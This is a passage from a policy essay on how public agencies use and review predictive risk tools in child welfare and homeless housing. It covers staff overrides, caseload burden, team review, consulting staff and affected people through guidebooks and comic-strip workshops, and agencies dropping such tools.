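Managers who track overrides can easily mistake them for resistance. Snow criticises the Stanford evaluation of Allegheny's tool for not considering that staff might have been ignoring the score when they overrode 39% of the high-risk defaults. Some may have been, but others may have read the score carefully and had good reasons to reject it, and the override rate can't be used to tell the two groups apart.

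Reviewers could instead examine a random sample of decisions, including those where staff agreed with the tool, and judge whether the reasoning was sound given what the worker knew at the time. Reviewing twenty cases a month at half an hour each would take ten hours. This would also find cases where staff followed a bad score, which counting overrides cannot do. Allegheny's 2024 plan for individual feedback covered only overrides, so it would have missed those cases.

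Reviewers may still be swayed by the score or by what happened later. Outside pressure is harder to remove, because managers can promise not to punish disagreement with the score but cannot make that promise for journalists or courts. One child-protection worker quoted in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* imagined the reaction if a child died after staff had departed from a score: "you had this tool and this tool told you". The Munro Review wanted English inspectors to look beyond deadlines, but the agencies in these studies do not seem to have tried a similar approach with a scoring tool.

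### Time for the work, and decisions by teams

Before launching a tool, an agency could ask staff to log how long the tool's tasks take for a few weeks, then reduce their caseloads to match. If a caseworker has 30 families and the tool adds ten minutes of recording per family each month, the extra work takes five hours a month, roughly the time the caseworker has for one family. An office of 100 such caseworkers would need three or four more people to keep up.

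Lowering caseloads to give workers time for the tool is the most direct answer to the complaint about burden, but agencies short of money are likely to avoid it. They may also grant the time at first and then let caseloads rise again. Allegheny reduced part of the burden by hiring data entry specialists to help with its screening tool. This moved the typing to other staff but would not have helped a supervisor interpret a puzzling score.

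Team review takes more staff time than review by a single supervisor. Colorado's teams of about five people spend up to ten minutes on a report, which adds up to as much as 50 minutes of staff time. At that rate, Allegheny would have needed about 9,800 hours, or more than five full-time posts, to review its 11,751 discretionary reports in 2017. A single supervisor spending six minutes on each report would have needed fewer than 1,200 hours.

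In return, an unsure worker gets colleagues' advice, and nobody has to defend a disagreement with the score by themselves. Milwaukee's staff valued this about 7ei. But a team can neglect a score as easily as one person can, as Eiermann and colleagues found with middling scores. The Colorado trial also did not test whether a team with a score does better than a supervisor with one.

### Asking staff before anyone builds the tool

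All these changes are easier to make before an agency has paid for a tool. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) offer a procedure for deciding whether to build one. They developed it between November 2022 and June 2023 with 32 people from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups: seven agency leaders, seven developers or analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. Because they could reach few frontline workers at the agencies, they also recruited social work students with field experience.

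Participants suggested what an agency should discuss, then commented on earlier participants' suggestions. This produced 132 questions, of which 52 concern the tool's goals and use, 38 social and legal matters, 18 data and modelling, and 24 how the agency will run the tool. One question is what new problems would arise if the tool worked perfectly. Another is what evidence shows that the training for frontline workers is adequate.

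An agency would use the questions in four steps:

1. A facilitator picks a topic and invites the people it concerns.
2. The group chooses questions, discusses them and notes disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the arguments against it and any remaining tasks.
4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments in meetings and online, and responds to them.

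The guidebook marks 19 of the questions on goals as the ones to start with. At five minutes each, they would take a little over an hour and a half.

Such a meeting might have helped one developer, whose leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any. The developer concluded that it would flag more cases than the agency could investigate. If someone had asked early on what would happen to those cases, the problem might have come up before anyone began work.

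Participants disagreed about how to involve frontline staff. One worker wanted attendance at meetings to be compulsory, because busy people would skip them and those who came might not be typical. The same worker thought colleagues might prefer to meet separately first and write down their concerns, explaining that "we are our clients' best advocates but not for ourselves".

The *Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston et al., 2024) does not give those colleagues a veto. Participants thought it unrealistic to require everyone to agree, so leaders can record an objection and carry on. The agencies planned pilots, but none seems to have published results. The project page still describes version 1 as a work in progress.

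Kuo and colleagues used comic strips to discuss the housing tool with people who might find 132 questions daunting. The tool had been running for more than two years. They gave it a pseudonym, but the county reports they cite describe the Allegheny Housing Assessment, which Rhema Vaithianathan's centre helped to develop. The software uses county records to predict whether a homeless person will, in the next 12 months, visit an emergency room more than four times, enter a mental health hospital or go to jail. It converts the result into a score from 1 to 10, which determines which waiting list the person joins.

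Each of the eight strips covered one part of the system, such as its purpose, its data or what it predicts. A participant read the opening panels and filled in a blank one with a proposal for how that part should work. The researcher then shared anonymous ideas from earlier participants and revealed what the county had chosen. Sessions were individual, so that homeless people did not have to criticise the system in front of county staff. The sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, and each participant received $60. The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services and 12 people who were or had been homeless.

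They found problems that a developer could act on. A county worker described someone who had gone to the emergency room every week, then moved into a tent and stopped going. That person's health had probably worsened, but their need would look lower in the records. Others pointed out that free clinics kept no medical records, and that survivors of domestic violence might give false details so that an abuser could not find them. One service provider thought the predictions measured costs to public institutions more than harm to people.

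The sessions also worked as training. One county worker felt able to be more open with people about their scores, and a woman who learned that the tool relied on old records decided to send the county her medical documents. But Kuo and colleagues report no change to the tool. They advise agencies to use the strips before spending heavily on a design, while its purpose can still change.

A shorter exercise can work when staff have no tool in front of them. Before building their prototype, Tan and colleagues ran workshops of about 90 minutes in which they showed social service staff what language models did well and badly, asked them to sketch tools quickly, and then asked about their concerns.

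Some American agencies now publish their own advice. The City of San Francisco's *SF AI Playbook + Implementation Worksheet* tells staff to confirm first that a problem needs AI, and to identify early how a tool might change workers' jobs. The GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives officials arguments to put to their leaders, including that early public feedback can save money later. But the handbook is about engaging residents, so an agency could follow it without consulting its own call screeners.

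### Dropping the tool

Consultation is of limited use if an agency will not consider doing without the tool. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* reports on workshops that raised this option with child-protection staff, lawyers, psychologists and parents whom agencies had investigated. The researchers worked independently of any agency, and two of the workshops were for parents only.

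Of 32 survey respondents, 19 disagreed that current risk models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Parents said that agencies punished families who needed support, and that a score would give investigators another reason to do so. One called it an extra layer to fight. Many staff agreed with the parents, but some participants thought a model could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

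They mostly proposed ordinary alternatives, such as better supervision and pay, smaller caseloads, team decisions, changes to the law and money for families. Some suggested simple checklists, but others had seen staff manipulate checklists to get the answer they wanted. The researchers concluded that agencies should not use predictive risk models in child welfare at all.

Participants also wanted agencies to use the data for other purposes. They suggested that software could evaluate caseworkers, foster homes and services, or advise teachers when a family needs help rather than a report to the authorities. One participant, who ran a private child welfare agency, said that six earlier cases meant the system had failed to help six times.

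The case for dropping the models is strong as an account of what many affected people want, but weaker as a prediction of what would happen to children. The researchers recruited partly through an organisation for affected parents and spoke to few people who had been in foster care. The Colorado trial also tested one of the alternatives in a way, and children seem to have fared worse when teams decided without a score. Smaller caseloads might do more good than any score, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

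The money for families would also have to come from somewhere other than the tool's budget. Allegheny paid the tool's developers more than $1 million, which would be a one-time payment of about $85 for each discretionary report the county received in 2017.

Some agencies have withdrawn their tools. Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its fraud detection system, MiDAS, after learning that more than 90% of the system's accusations were false, but by then it had used MiDAS for over two years. Many child welfare agencies have dropped models from private companies because of high error rates and secrecy. In St Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers blocked a tool for predicting which children would enter the juvenile justice system. Poland and Denmark ended their systems for scoring unemployed people. Errors, legal problems and public opposition feature more often in these accounts than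 extra work for staff, perhaps because staff can usually cope with it.

### What managers say in reply

Managers mainly argue that a careful, unhurried professional would seldom be making the decision if there were no score. Before Allegheny County had a score, it could not check whether staff gave the same facts the same weight. Snow found that most people who combine a tool with their judgement also bring in their biases, which supports the managers' argument. A participant in the child welfare workshops similarly asked whether letting a caseworker override a tool was itself "a form of bias".

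This justifies keeping some record of why staff depart from a score, but not pressuring them to agree with it. A consistent score can be wrong in the same way every time, as the housing tool's may be for people who have stopped going to hospitals. Allegheny's evaluators also did not detect that call screeners had become more consistent with one another.

The housing tool replaced a questionnaire that took applicants a long time and asked whether they had exchanged sex for money or sold drugs for someone. The county doubted that people always answered accurately, and feared that the questions would make them relive traumatic experiences. It could house fewer than half of those who needed a home, so it would have had to rank them even without the model. The savings from the change went mainly to applicants and the county, while field workers had to explain scores they did not understand. Some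 of those savings could pay for training and for somebody to answer field workers' comments.

Managers also have to account for decisions to courts, politicians and families, and a recorded score and reason are easier to examine than a hunch. Managers can hold the tool to the same standard. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* recommends training both leaders and frontline staff to evaluate software, and getting them to agree on the criteria. An agency could set those criteria before launch, including the error rate and the number of extra staff hours at which it would stop using the tool. With such criteria, Michigan's agency might have looked for false accusations in the first months.
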